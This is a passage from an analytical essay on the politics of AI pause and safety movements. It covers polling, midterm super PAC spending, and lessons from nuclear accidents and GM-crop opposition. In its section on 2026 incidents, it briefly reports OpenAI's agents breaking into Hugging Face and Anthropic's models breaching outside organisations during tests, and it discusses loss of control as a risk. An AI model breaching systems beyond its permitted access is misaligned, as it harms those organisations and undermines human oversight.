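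Campaigners could use their own recruitment to test the claim about changing minds. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial of its advertising, with over 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. An AI group could similarly show each person one of two adverts at random, the first about jobs or children and the second about extinction. It would then treat all its recruits alike, tell them about loss of control, and after six months or a year ask them to do something about it.

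The request should be for real action on catastrophic risk, such as signing a petition for a pause treaty or joining a march for one. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes a suitable way to measure signing, the easier of the two. Participants first rated their support for a petition and could then sign the real one with their name and email address, so the researchers could measure agreement and action separately.

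The important result would be the share of people shown each advert who later act on catastrophic risk. Suppose 100,000 people see each advert. The extinction advert recruits 100 people, and 60 of them later act on catastrophic risk. The jobs advert recruits 400, and 10% of them, or 40 people, later do the same. To match the extinction advert, the jobs advert would need 15% of its recruits to act.

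With numbers this small, a gap between 60 and 40 could just about be due to chance, so about 200,000 people would need to see each advert. That would make the trial slightly larger than Extinction Rebellion's. It would also show what happens to the people recruited by the jobs advert if their employers or government give them what they wanted in the meantime.

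## Public attention to technically complex issues

Pause groups are far too small to swing an election by themselves. They march mainly to get attention, hoping politicians will act once the wider public cares about AI. Most Americans already worry about AI, but people don't necessarily vote on the issues that worry them.

### Concern, support and salience

Polls can measure at least three things about an issue:

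- Concern is how worried people say they are. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of American adults agreed with that statement in late September 2026. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.
- Support for a policy is whether people say they favour it when a pollster asks. In the Annenberg survey of July 2026, about two thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI.
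- Salience is how much weight an issue has for the public relative to other issues. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters in the November midterms named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for everything else put together, including AI.

The salience of AI itself is hard to measure because pollsters don't always offer it as an answer. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* describes a CNN poll that asked voters to pick the top issue from the economy, democracy, crime, foreign policy, healthcare and immigration. A voter whose top issue was AI would have had to choose one of those instead.

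CBS News asked a different question and got a much higher figure. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. But people can call any number of issues major factors. In the CNN poll, 62% of those who voted for Democratic House candidates said corruption was crucial to their vote and 59% said the same of the cost of living, so at least 21% must have said both. The CBS question was also about data centres, which people oppose mostly for reasons other than loss of control.

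Politicians have good reason to care more about salience than about concern. Suppose a member of Congress opposes AI regulation in a district with 100,000 voters, and 65,000 of them disagree with her. If 2% of those who disagree would vote against her over the issue, she loses 1,300 votes. If a campaign persuaded another 10,000 people to disagree, without making anyone care more, she would lose 200 more votes. If it instead raised the 2% to 6% without persuading anyone new, she would lose 2,600 more.

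People's answers to polls about an issue they rarely think about also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov's polls that year, which used different wordings, put support at 58% to 61%. These are all majorities, but campaigners can expect to lose some of that support once opponents start advertising.

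Rising attention could also divide the parties, as it did over climate change. In the September poll that Labow reports, 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. But similar shares of both parties said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

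### Who decides when an issue is complex

In a 1986 article on American regulation, the political scientist William Gormley sorted issues by their salience and their complexity. An issue is complex, in his sense, if it raises factual questions that laypeople can't answer. He gave each combination a name and argued that different people tend to control each:

| | Low complexity | High complexity |
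|---|---|---|
| High salience | "Hearing room" politics: elected politicians, citizens' groups and journalists. Example: a ban on smoking in bars | "Operating room" politics: politicians under public pressure, with experts and senior officials. Example: licensing a nuclear plant |
| Low salience | "Street-level" politics: junior officials and the firms they inspect. Example: restaurant hygiene | "Board room" politics: companies and senior officials. Example: how much capital a bank must hold |

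Rules for training powerful AI models are complex, and even specialists disagree about which tests would show that a model could not escape human control. Until recently few voters had thought about these rules, which put them in the "board room" category of complex issues that get little public attention. By autumn 2026 they were moving toward the "operating room" category of complex issues that get a lot of it. Jon Ossoff, who won re-election to the Senate in Georgia, attacked technology bosses for building bunkers while warning of extinction. But seven in ten voters named the economy or democracy as the top issue, so AI rules have not yet reached the second category.

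Data centres are a "hearing room" issue, meaning one that draws wide public attention and that residents can judge without an expert. Ordinary citizens have the most influence on issues of this kind. Opponents of data centres have been winning, but their record is therefore weak evidence of how citizens would do on the rules for training AI models.

Campaigners can try to make an issue easier to understand by simplifying what they ask for. The nuclear freeze campaign did this with arms control, which had until then mostly meant treaty limits on launchers and warheads. "Pause AI" is similarly easier to understand than a testing regime. But a simple demand can still require a complicated law. For a pause, someone would have to decide what counts as a more capable model and how to catch a company that trains one in secret.

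### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Managers cared a great deal about these rules and hardly any voters did. Culpepper argued that this was why each country's rules largely followed what its managers wanted.

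On his account, this happens even without bribery or large donations. Politicians gain nothing from mastering a subject that voters ignore, so they defer to managers, who know it well. Governments then let working groups full of business people draft the rules, or let an industry write its own code. Journalists also depend on business to understand the issue. Executive pay was different because it made headlines, so politicians could win votes by attacking it, and managers' expertise counted for less.

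AI companies have had many of these advantages. *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* (2026), an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that no other industry is allowed to assess the risks of its own products and decide whether they are safe to release. This is an exaggeration, since American carmakers certify their own cars, but they do so against detailed federal standards, and there are no comparable standards for the most powerful AI models.

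An important difference between AI and takeovers is that AI companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic has paid for a campaign in favour of stricter rules. When an industry is divided, politicians who defer to business still have to choose which companies to side with, so outsiders may get some of what they want without much public attention.

Technically complex issues may not keep public attention for long. In 1991 Peter May wrote about "policies without publics", in areas where specialists care about a problem but few organised groups do. In earthquake safety, for example, engineers know which buildings are likely to collapse, but few people campaign to have them strengthened. A government can adopt sensible rules with little opposition, and then find that few people defend them when building owners complain about the cost.

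Transformer lists Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required AI developers to report information to the government, and the EU's 2024 AI Act among the successes of AI safety advocates who worked behind the scenes. The Trump administration rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. A mass movement might not have saved either, since Trump had partisan reasons to undo Biden's work, but he had no large group of voters to offend.

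### How long attention lasts

Public attention rarely stays high. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle with five stages:

1. Experts are alarmed by a problem that the public hasn't noticed.
2. The public discovers it, often after a dramatic event, and is confident that someone can solve it.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the causes of the problem.
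4. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The issue gets only occasional attention, though more than it had at the start.

Downs expected public attention to fade when most people don't suffer from a problem, when its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when it isn't exciting enough to hold an audience. Loss of control over AI fits the first two conditions well, because nobody has suffered from it and hundreds of millions of people like using AI. It is less clear whether it fits the third, because an AI system breaking out of a test is exciting news, but the tenth such story may not be. The cycle is only a tendency, and a series of incidents could keep attention high for years.

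Downs also noticed that the organisations and programmes set up during a period of excitement usually outlast it. The United States created its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, the year of the first Earth Day. Public interest in pollution then fell, but the agency kept enforcing the rules. A movement that gets a good law passed during a brief peak of attention may not need another for a long time.

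This makes it important to have a law ready. Public attention gives politicians a reason to learn about an issue, makes it harder for companies to settle it in private, and creates voters who might defend a rule later. But attention doesn't produce the rule, and a protest outside OpenAI's office can't settle its details. A law that paused the training of more capable models would have to specify how inspectors should measure capability, whether companies could keep improving models they had already trained, and what would end the pause.

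If nobody has a good proposal ready when public attention peaks, legislators will probably pass a symbolic measure, as the House of Representatives did with the nuclear freeze in 1983, or use a draft that companies have prepared. A bad law can be worse than a symbolic one, because an agency built around the wrong test is likely to last as long as a well-designed one.

### The case against an AI safety movement

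Some people who want safer AI think a mass movement would make good policy less likely. In the essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argues that public attention would be impossible to steer, that more popular causes would take over the movement's demands, and that credible organisations would suffer by association.

He thinks attention is hard to steer because useful AI policy keeps changing. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations per training run, their demand would be unworkable now. Specialists can drop an outdated proposal, but members of a movement tend to see a change of demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can observe the risk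 of extinction that way.

This is a good objection to technical demands but a weaker one to simple demands. Leicht's own example of a successful movement is the campaign for Britain to leave the EU, which united people with very different motives behind one policy. He says AI safety has no goal that ambitious, but PauseAI has one, and its proposed treaty depends on broad agreement that AI is safe rather than on a fixed number of calculations. The lack of any measure like road deaths is a harder problem. Supporters of a pause could check whether training had stopped, but they would find it difficult to tell when it was safe to start again.

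He argues that loss of control is too complicated to attract a mass following, so organisers would appeal to fears about jobs, the environment and powerful companies. These more popular concerns would capture the movement. Politicians could then satisfy a public that wanted "AI regulation" without making a catastrophe less likely. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer much the same, and said the two sides already disagree about the facts on some subjects, such as data centres' water use.

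The midterms partly support this. The Business Times reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called for a moratorium on building data centres until the state had legal protections. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan, supported a 50% public stake in the largest AI companies. But he also wanted an agency to evaluate the most advanced models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and that could reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

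Most of the anger behind these demands, which is about data centres and jobs, arose without PauseAI's help and would remain if every pause group closed. Leicht's warning is therefore a better reason to be careful about alliances than to stay out of public debate, because other people will choose the demands whether or not safety groups take part.

The damage by association would come from protesters' worst actions. Most people know little about AI safety, so they may judge the whole field by whoever is on the news. Opponents can also point out that protest groups and research institutes share funders. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by a Stop AI activist. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but not everyone who saw the story would have read their statements.

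Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones when the public can tell them apart. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021. The public disliked them, but they drew attention to home insulation, and she says moderate groups then made progress on it. Insulation was not a strange cause, though, and people who already suspect that AI takeover is science fiction may be quicker to write off everyone who talks about it.

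Leicht also worries that organisers could make existing public support count for less. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. He thinks senators did so partly because they believed the opposition to the ban was genuine, and that they would have discounted it if safety funders had been paying for it. His worry was reasonable when a few thousand phone calls were the main evidence of voters' views, but it is less of a concern now that exit polls have measured those views directly. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

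He would prefer small organisations that each speak for one group, such as young people, workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Such groups are harder to capture, and their failures don't embarrass anyone else. They avoid asking for a pause, so this is a strategy for making AI safer rather than stopping its development.

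Rogers replies that people in technical and policy jobs underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. She may be right, but this doesn't answer Leicht's concern about how fast a movement can change its demands, because even a movement made up entirely of engineers might refuse to give up a slogan.

A better reply is that keeping the public out would leave the issue to industry rather than to neutral experts. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that campaigners shouldn't let the industry set the narrative the way oil companies once did on climate. Culpepper similarly argues that companies do best when nobody else is paying attention. By the time Leicht wrote his essay, some AI companies were also preparing to spend heavily on elections.

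### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI in the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and others |
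| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many were in safe seats and would have won without its help. The clearest contest between the networks was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost even though Public First spent more.

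Candidates backed by the industry did badly in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in South Carolina on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which counts AI and cryptocurrency money together, reports that the side with that money lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result by the next morning.

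Nobody has yet separated the effect of AI spending from the effect of the Democratic wave, so the election results don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, for reasons that had much more to do with Trump and the cost of living, and much of the industry's money had gone to Republicans. Groups on the other side also lost races. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* says that several Republicans whom Public First supported were defeated.

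The super PACs' behaviour is also hard to interpret. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that they changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), citing his analysis, reported that by late October the two biggest networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Culpepper would expect companies to retreat from an issue once the public is watching. But Public First also largely stayed out of the general elections, although most voters were on its side. Leading the Future's explanation, that money goes further in primaries because fewer voters know the candidates, could account for both.

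There is better evidence that donations didn't buy loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, called for federal safeguards. The Bores race also caused problems for the group's donors. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift after many OpenAI employees objected.

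Pause groups gained less from this than safety groups did. Public First wants transparency and testing, and its backers include a company that trains some of the most capable models, so it is unlikely to fund a campaign to stop training them. The industry's opponents also have to pass legislation, while the industry often only needs to block it. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Companies that oppose it therefore need only 41 senators, and they can seek that support after public attention has faded.

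## Triggering events: nuclear accidents and the AI incidents of 2026

Campaigners often expect an accident to bring the attention that their arguments haven't. In a February press release, PauseAI (2026) said it hoped the British government would not need a large-scale disaster before it took AI seriously. Nuclear power has had three famous accidents, and each affected politics far more in some countries than in others. Its history is therefore a good guide to what an AI accident might do for pause groups.

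### Triggering events and warning shots

A triggering event is a publicised event that quickly draws attention to a problem, whether or not it caused harm. A warning shot is an event that shows a danger is real but stops short of catastrophe. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* adds that the damage must be visible, but people can miss a warning shot completely. In 1966, part of the core of a reactor near Detroit melted, and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak mention an American meltdown of this kind, leaks at Windscale in Britain and the contamination of a large area of the Urals, all of which received little or no attention at the time.

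An event can also turn people against a technology without showing that anything is wrong with it. The cattle disease BSE and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made Europeans uneasy about GM crops, though neither involved them.

### Why some events lead to protest

In 1981 the sociologist Edward Walsh published a study of protest around Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor had partly melted down two years earlier. About 140,000 people had temporarily left their homes. McCarthy and Zald had assumed that a society always has enough discontent for a movement, but at Three Mile Island the accident had created discontent within days. Walsh called this a "suddenly imposed grievance".

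He didn't think an accident was enough by itself. *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985), on citizens' groups and radioactive waste, repeats his point that people organise more easily where a protest ideology already exists. It also suggests that man-made hazards trouble people more than natural ones because people believe scientists understand the man-made ones and could control them. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988), in *Differential Paths to Political Activism*, compared activists who lived near the same reactor, from four groups that formed after the accident, and found two separate paths into protest.

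The political scientist Thomas Birkland focused more on how events affect policy. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse could follow, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. This timing leaves officials and companies little chance to settle on a reassuring story. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, television viewers saw the dying seabirds as soon as members of Congress did. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for over a decade, and it passed a law the following year.

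Roger Kasperson and colleagues set out a broader theory, the social amplification of risk, in 1988. News of an event passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, officials, campaign groups and friends. Each station can make the risk seem larger or smaller by choosing what to pass on, how often to repeat it and what to compare it with. People's reactions can then lower house prices, lead to new laws and create distrust of similar technologies. In 1987, for example, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died, but over 100,000 queued for radiation checks, and buyers elsewhere in Brazil avoided the region's produce.

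A small accident can have a large effect if people read it as a sign that the experts don't understand their own system. This could easily apply to AI agents that escape from a test. But the theory is hard to test, because researchers can wait until they see the reaction, then explain a strong one as amplification and a weak one as the opposite. Calling a reaction amplified also assumes that somebody knows the true size of the risk, and nobody knows how large the risk of loss of control is.

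### Resistance before the accidents

The movement against nuclear power was already large before its first famous accident. In West Germany the breakthrough came at Wyhl, a village in a wine-growing area near the French border. Many local farmers feared that mist from the cooling towers would harm their grapes, a concern they could understand without technical knowledge. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, describes how a few hundred people occupied the building site in early 1975. The police removed them, but within days several thousand came back. They stayed for most of the year, until the state government and the builder agreed to a moratorium, and the plant was never built.

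The occupiers also ran an informal college on the site, where sympathetic scientists gave talks about reactors. In 1977, people from the campaign helped found the Öko-Institut in Freiburg, which supplied citizens' groups with their own experts. In the United States, the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged official claims about reactor safety.

Such counter-experts were especially useful in Germany because the courts had to consider technical evidence. A 1976 law allowed a licence only if the builder had taken every precaution that current science and technology made necessary. In France, according to Kolb, lawsuits tended to be about whether officials had followed the licensing procedure, so technical evidence was little help. AI campaigners have eminent scientists on their side, but how much this helps them similarly depends on whether a court or agency has to respond to the scientists'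 arguments.

Campaigners could create triggering events themselves. Nuclear power hardly came up in the West German election of autumn 1976. Shortly afterwards, builders moved equipment onto a site at Brokdorf overnight, and about 10,000 demonstrators came and fought the police. Nuclear power immediately became the top national issue. A French march at Malville in July 1977 drew 40,000 to 60,000 people and also turned violent. One protester died, and the French movement never fully recovered. Kolb thinks the outcomes differed because Germany's governing parties split over nuclear power while France's parties largely stayed united.

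### Three Mile Island

Before the accident of March 1979, about 60% of Americans supported building nuclear plants and 30% opposed it, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*. Straight afterwards, each side had about 45%. The share with no opinion fell from over 20% to under 10%. The earlier figures add up to more than 100%, so they must come from different polls, but they all show people making up their minds. Support recovered after a few months and then fell again, partly because a public report on the accident brought a second wave of news coverage.

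The accident killed nobody at the time, and some earlier ones that drew far less attention had. The essay gives three main reasons for the difference:

- *The China Syndrome*, a film about a power company covering up a near-meltdown, had come out less than two weeks earlier.
- The networks gave 40% of their evening news to the accident in its first week.
- The company contradicted itself. Its spokesman said there was absolutely no risk of a meltdown, and soon afterwards the government's regulator said there was one.

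In one poll, 36% expected a mushroom cloud, which a power reactor can't produce. So people can be alarmed by a technology they don't understand, and misunderstanding it can make them more afraid. The film is a less encouraging precedent for AI groups. It was realistic enough for journalists to use it to explain the news, but a journalist who uses *The Terminator* to explain an AI incident will probably make the incident sound less plausible.

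Protests grew quickly after the accident, drawing about 100,000 people in Washington that May and nearly 200,000 in New York in September. Policy changed less. President Carter appointed a commission and the regulator was reorganised, but according to the essay, the regulator remained bad at inspecting plants and the industry's own safety programme worked better. This verdict is tentative because the essay is based on about 50 hours' work on a single case.

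French opinion responded differently. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* reports that over 75% of people in France thought a similar accident could happen there, and that they would not hear the truth if it did. Yet 45% wanted to continue the nuclear programme and 37% were opposed, a slightly better result for the industry than before the accident. Few thought they could influence the decision. People can evidently believe a danger is real and distrust the authorities without opposing the programme.

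### Chernobyl in four countries

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 came close to a natural experiment, because one accident reached many countries within days. If a suddenly imposed grievance were enough to cause protest, all of them should have reacted in roughly the same way. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted anti-nuclear protests in four countries from newspaper reports between 1975 and 1989:

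| | Situation when the accident happened | Protest afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | A campaign against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf had drawn 80,000 people less than a month earlier | A surge in both protests and turnout |
| Switzerland | Construction of a disputed plant at Kaiseraugst was about to start | A few mass demonstrations |
| France | The movement was tiny, and every major party backed nuclear power | A few more protests, no significant rise in turnout |
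| Netherlands | The movement had mostly dissolved after a defeat in 1981 | No change, with a few dozen people at each rally |

The Germans had an organisation, a building site to march to and a large party, the Social Democrats, that already opposed the Wackersdorf plant. The Dutch government was about to choose a site for two new power stations, which might have given protesters a target too, but an election was close and ministers quickly postponed the decision. The Swiss government did much the same in October, and protest there didn't grow further.

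Governments also affected how dangerous the accident seemed. French authorities claimed that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border, and no major politician contradicted them. The West German government also reassured the public, but it couldn't control the states and towns, and several of them closed playgrounds and banned the sale of fresh vegetables. At one bridge over the Rhine, Germans left their lettuces in the ground while French authorities across the river declared very similar ones harmless.

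An obvious objection is that protest matched exposure to radiation. Over the first year, the average dose was higher in Germany and Switzerland than in France and the Netherlands, and so was the level of protest. Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that nobody could have known these averages in the first weeks, and that parts of France recorded up to 400 times the normal level. Brokdorf, in a lightly affected part of northern Germany, drew mass demonstrations, while there was little or no protest at either Dutch power station. The reply is convincing, but with only four countries and one newspaper for each, it can't rule out every other difference between the countries as an explanation.

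They also make a bolder claim, that people come to see nuclear power as a problem after a movement has stopped it. In 1978, opponents slightly outnumbered supporters in France and were the minority in Denmark. By 1987, France had built its plants and supporters led by 3 points, whereas Denmark had built none and opponents led by 49. Italy fits the claim poorly, because opponents led by 46 points in 1987, the year Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and the government closed the plants only afterwards. The claim probably holds best for countries like France, where people gave up their opposition after failing to stop the plants.

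Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* names Chernobyl as an event that mobilised the anti-nuclear movement and argues that trigger events amplify movements more than they create them. The Dutch and French cases support the argument better than the example.

### Fukushima

The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 forced more than 150,000 people in Japan to leave their homes. Huge crowds protested in Tokyo in 2012, but that December voters elected a party that favoured nuclear power, and utilities began restarting reactors in 2015.

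Germany suffered no harm from the Fukushima accident but reacted much more strongly. Angela Merkel's government suspended the seven oldest reactors within days. Two weeks after the accident, the Greens won enough votes to lead the state of Baden-Württemberg, where Wyhl is. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023.

The German movement had been active just before the accident, as it had been in 1986. In September 2010, tens of thousands had marched in Berlin against Merkel's plan to keep reactors running longer. Merkel could also return to something close to the phase-out law that a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed in 2002, rather than invent a policy during a crisis.

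### Open states, weak states and divided elites

Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He asked how easily outsiders could influence each government's decisions and how easily that government could carry them out.

| | Strong at carrying out policy | Weak at carrying out policy |
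|---|---|---|
| Open to outsiders | Sweden: parties took up the issue and policy changed | United States: hearings and lawsuits led to delay and stalemate |
| Closed to outsiders | France: confrontation, and hardly any change | West Germany: occupations and lawsuits led to delay and stalemate |

Kitschelt argues that a movement can win in two ways, neither of which was available to French campaigners. It can persuade the government, which is easier if the system is open, or obstruct a project the government has already approved, which is easier if the state is weak.

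Kolb, who worked for a German foundation that supports protest movements, tested this idea on 18 countries. For each one, he calculated the share of its reactors that the industry had cancelled or shut before Chernobyl for reasons other than technical or economic ones. The openness of the political system made no significant difference across all 18 countries, but it did among the 14 that had gone furthest with nuclear power. The other four, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, had only plans for reactors when protest began, and all four dropped their plans.

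Disagreement among politicians was the best predictor of success, and hostile public opinion also helped. The strength of the movement had no significant effect by itself. The French movement was one of the strongest but achieved almost nothing, while the Dutch movement was moderately strong and prevented most of the country's planned reactors. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* likewise concludes that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change nuclear policy.

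These correlations come from few cases, and the factors tend to occur together. Kolb also relied on histories of the conflict to rate how divided each country's politicians were, and historians who know that a government backed down may pay more attention to its internal disputes. Protest may also have helped to divide the politicians, in which case a strong movement would matter, but only indirectly.

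AI campaigners are in a worse position than Danish campaigners were, because companies have already built powerful models and the data centres to run them. But a pause would leave existing models in use, so it is a smaller demand than closing a working reactor. AI companies and politicians also disagree openly about regulation, and French campaigners had less disagreement of this kind to exploit.

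### Did protest or economics stop the reactors?

Before 1973, American demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. Growth then slowed to 2% or 3%. At 2.5%, demand rises by only 28% in ten years, so a utility that had ordered reactors for a doubling no longer needed most of them. Borrowing also became more expensive, which was a serious problem for utilities with half-built plants. Utilities had already cancelled dozens of orders before Three Mile Island, so it is hard to credit the accident with stopping those projects.

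Britain is another reason for caution. In 1988 nuclear power's share of Britain's electricity was only 44% of the share planners had intended in 1974, although the country's anti-nuclear movement was very weak. The industry's own troubles explain most of that shortfall.

Kolb accepts that economics mattered but argues that protest was partly responsible for nuclear power's poor economics. Lawsuits delayed construction, and German officials took longer over each licence because they wanted it to survive in court. Stricter safety requirements also meant more concrete, steel and design work. A 1981 study estimated that German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without delays from court orders and changes in safety rules. The difference probably overstates the effect of protest, because engineers would have wanted some of those changes anyway.

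Delay and falling demand also reinforced each other. Suppose a utility ordered a reactor in 1973 that was due to open in 1980. If it opened on time, the utility would run it even if demand was lower than expected. If lawsuits delayed the opening until 1986, the utility would have six more years to notice that it didn't need the reactor and cancel it.

Protest probably did the most damage to projects that were already becoming poor investments. If the same is true of AI, obstruction will slow companies much more when investors have started to doubt them than when money is plentiful.

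### The AI incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning shot, but at first it was a poor triggering event. By OpenAI's account, the break-in took place on 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, and detailed reports came out on 26 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and it reported a fourth incident in September. The public therefore learned what had happened bit by bit, largely when the companies chose to disclose it, which is the opposite of what Birkland thought a triggering event needed. That may be why most of Engagious's focus groups had still not heard of the break-in in August.

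The clearest response was a rise in sign-ups at PauseAI, which Formosa Deportiva describes as a confederation of groups in 17 countries. Weekly sign-ups doubled after the break-in and reached almost seven times that level in the September week of Jacob Coxon's warning. No AI system did anything new that week, yet his warning seems to have recruited far more people than the break-in did. One man's frightening one-sentence warning is easier to report than a complicated security failure. But PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which may have brought in some of the volunteers, and by then readers had seen two months of bad news about AI.

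Other measures changed less, or can't show whether they changed:

- Polls: the Annenberg survey ended in July, too early to capture much of a reaction. The late September poll on the pace of AI is a single reading taken after the incidents, so it can't show what they did.
- Turnout: the San Francisco protest on 17 September, soon after Coxon's warning, was far smaller than the one in July.
- Hearings: Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. New York's city council held a hearing on AI risks on 5 October.
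- Legislation: the most prominent federal response was not a law. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

Formosa Deportiva notes that Trump wanted companies to "self-police" even though some of them were asking for binding rules. The accord is a smaller concession than the Dutch government made in 1986, when it postponed two power stations. It does not stop the training that pause groups object to, although OpenAI did pause some of its own training.

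PauseAI was in some ways better prepared than the Dutch movement had been in 1986, since it had staff, branches and a demand before the news broke. But it lacked a protest site like Wackersdorf. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, calls data centres a "very physical, concrete object of protest", and they have helped other groups gain supporters. In Scotland, where developers plan at least 21 of them, the supporter list of one rural conservation charity has grown from 400 to 4,000. Concern about AI was therefore producing recruits for reasons unconnected with the break-in, and some of PauseAI's new volunteers might have joined anyway.

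### Two marches in London

London had a large AI march in February, before the incidents, and another in November, after them. Transformer put the February crowd at about 300, but Yeni Şafak gives only "hundreds" for November, so these figures don't show whether turnout changed after the incidents.

The November march could have drawn 200 people or 800, so the crowd may have shrunk from about 300 in February or more than doubled. The organisers were also different. Pull the Plug had brought about half of the February crowd, so PauseAI's share was roughly 150, while PauseAI's British branch organised the November march. If 200 people came in November, all of them through PauseAI, the crowd was a third smaller than in February but PauseAI's own turnout was a third larger.

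Nobody knows how many people would have marched in November if the incidents had never happened, and exact counts would not change that. If the number would have been 300 again, as in February, then 400 marchers looks like a modest success. But AI protests in London were already growing fast. The February crowd was more than seven times as large as the one in summer 2025, which drew a few dozen people, perhaps 40. Another increase of that size would have brought over 2,000 people in November, and 400 would look like a failure. Comparing the February and November counts cannot show which reading is right.

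Other events between the two marches included Coxon's resignation, the American midterms and Anthropic's stock market debut two days before the November march. Therefore, even a large and certain increase could not be credited to the July break-in alone.

PauseAI's weekly sign-ups would be a much better test, because they cover many weeks before and after each event. If the organisation published them by country, researchers could copy the Chernobyl study and ask why the same news led more people to join in some places than in others. Pollsters could also look for surveys that happened to be under way when Coxon's warning appeared, and compare people who answered just before it with those who answered just after.

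## Opposition to technologies before harm is shown: genetically modified crops and other cases

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops had no equivalent of nuclear power's three famous accidents, and nobody had shown that GM food made anyone ill. Yet the European Union stopped approving new GM crops for about five years from the late 1990s. Pause groups also want governments to act before a catastrophe, so this is one of the few victories they can reasonably hope to learn from. Other early campaigns against new technologies achieved much less.

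### Little interest until 1996

Scientists first spliced genes into bacteria in 1973 and produced the first GM plants about ten years later. The first GM crops to reach Europe were designed mainly for farmers. Monsanto's soya could survive the company's weedkiller, and the Swiss firm Novartis sold a maize with a bacterial gene that made it poisonous to a common caterpillar.

In the 1980s the German Greens and a few British environmentalists questioned the safety of genetic engineering, but hardly anyone else took notice. A European directive of 1990 required companies to get permission before they tested or sold a GM organism. In 1992 the French parliament debated how to apply it, but discussion stayed within a fairly small circle until late 1996, according to *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003).

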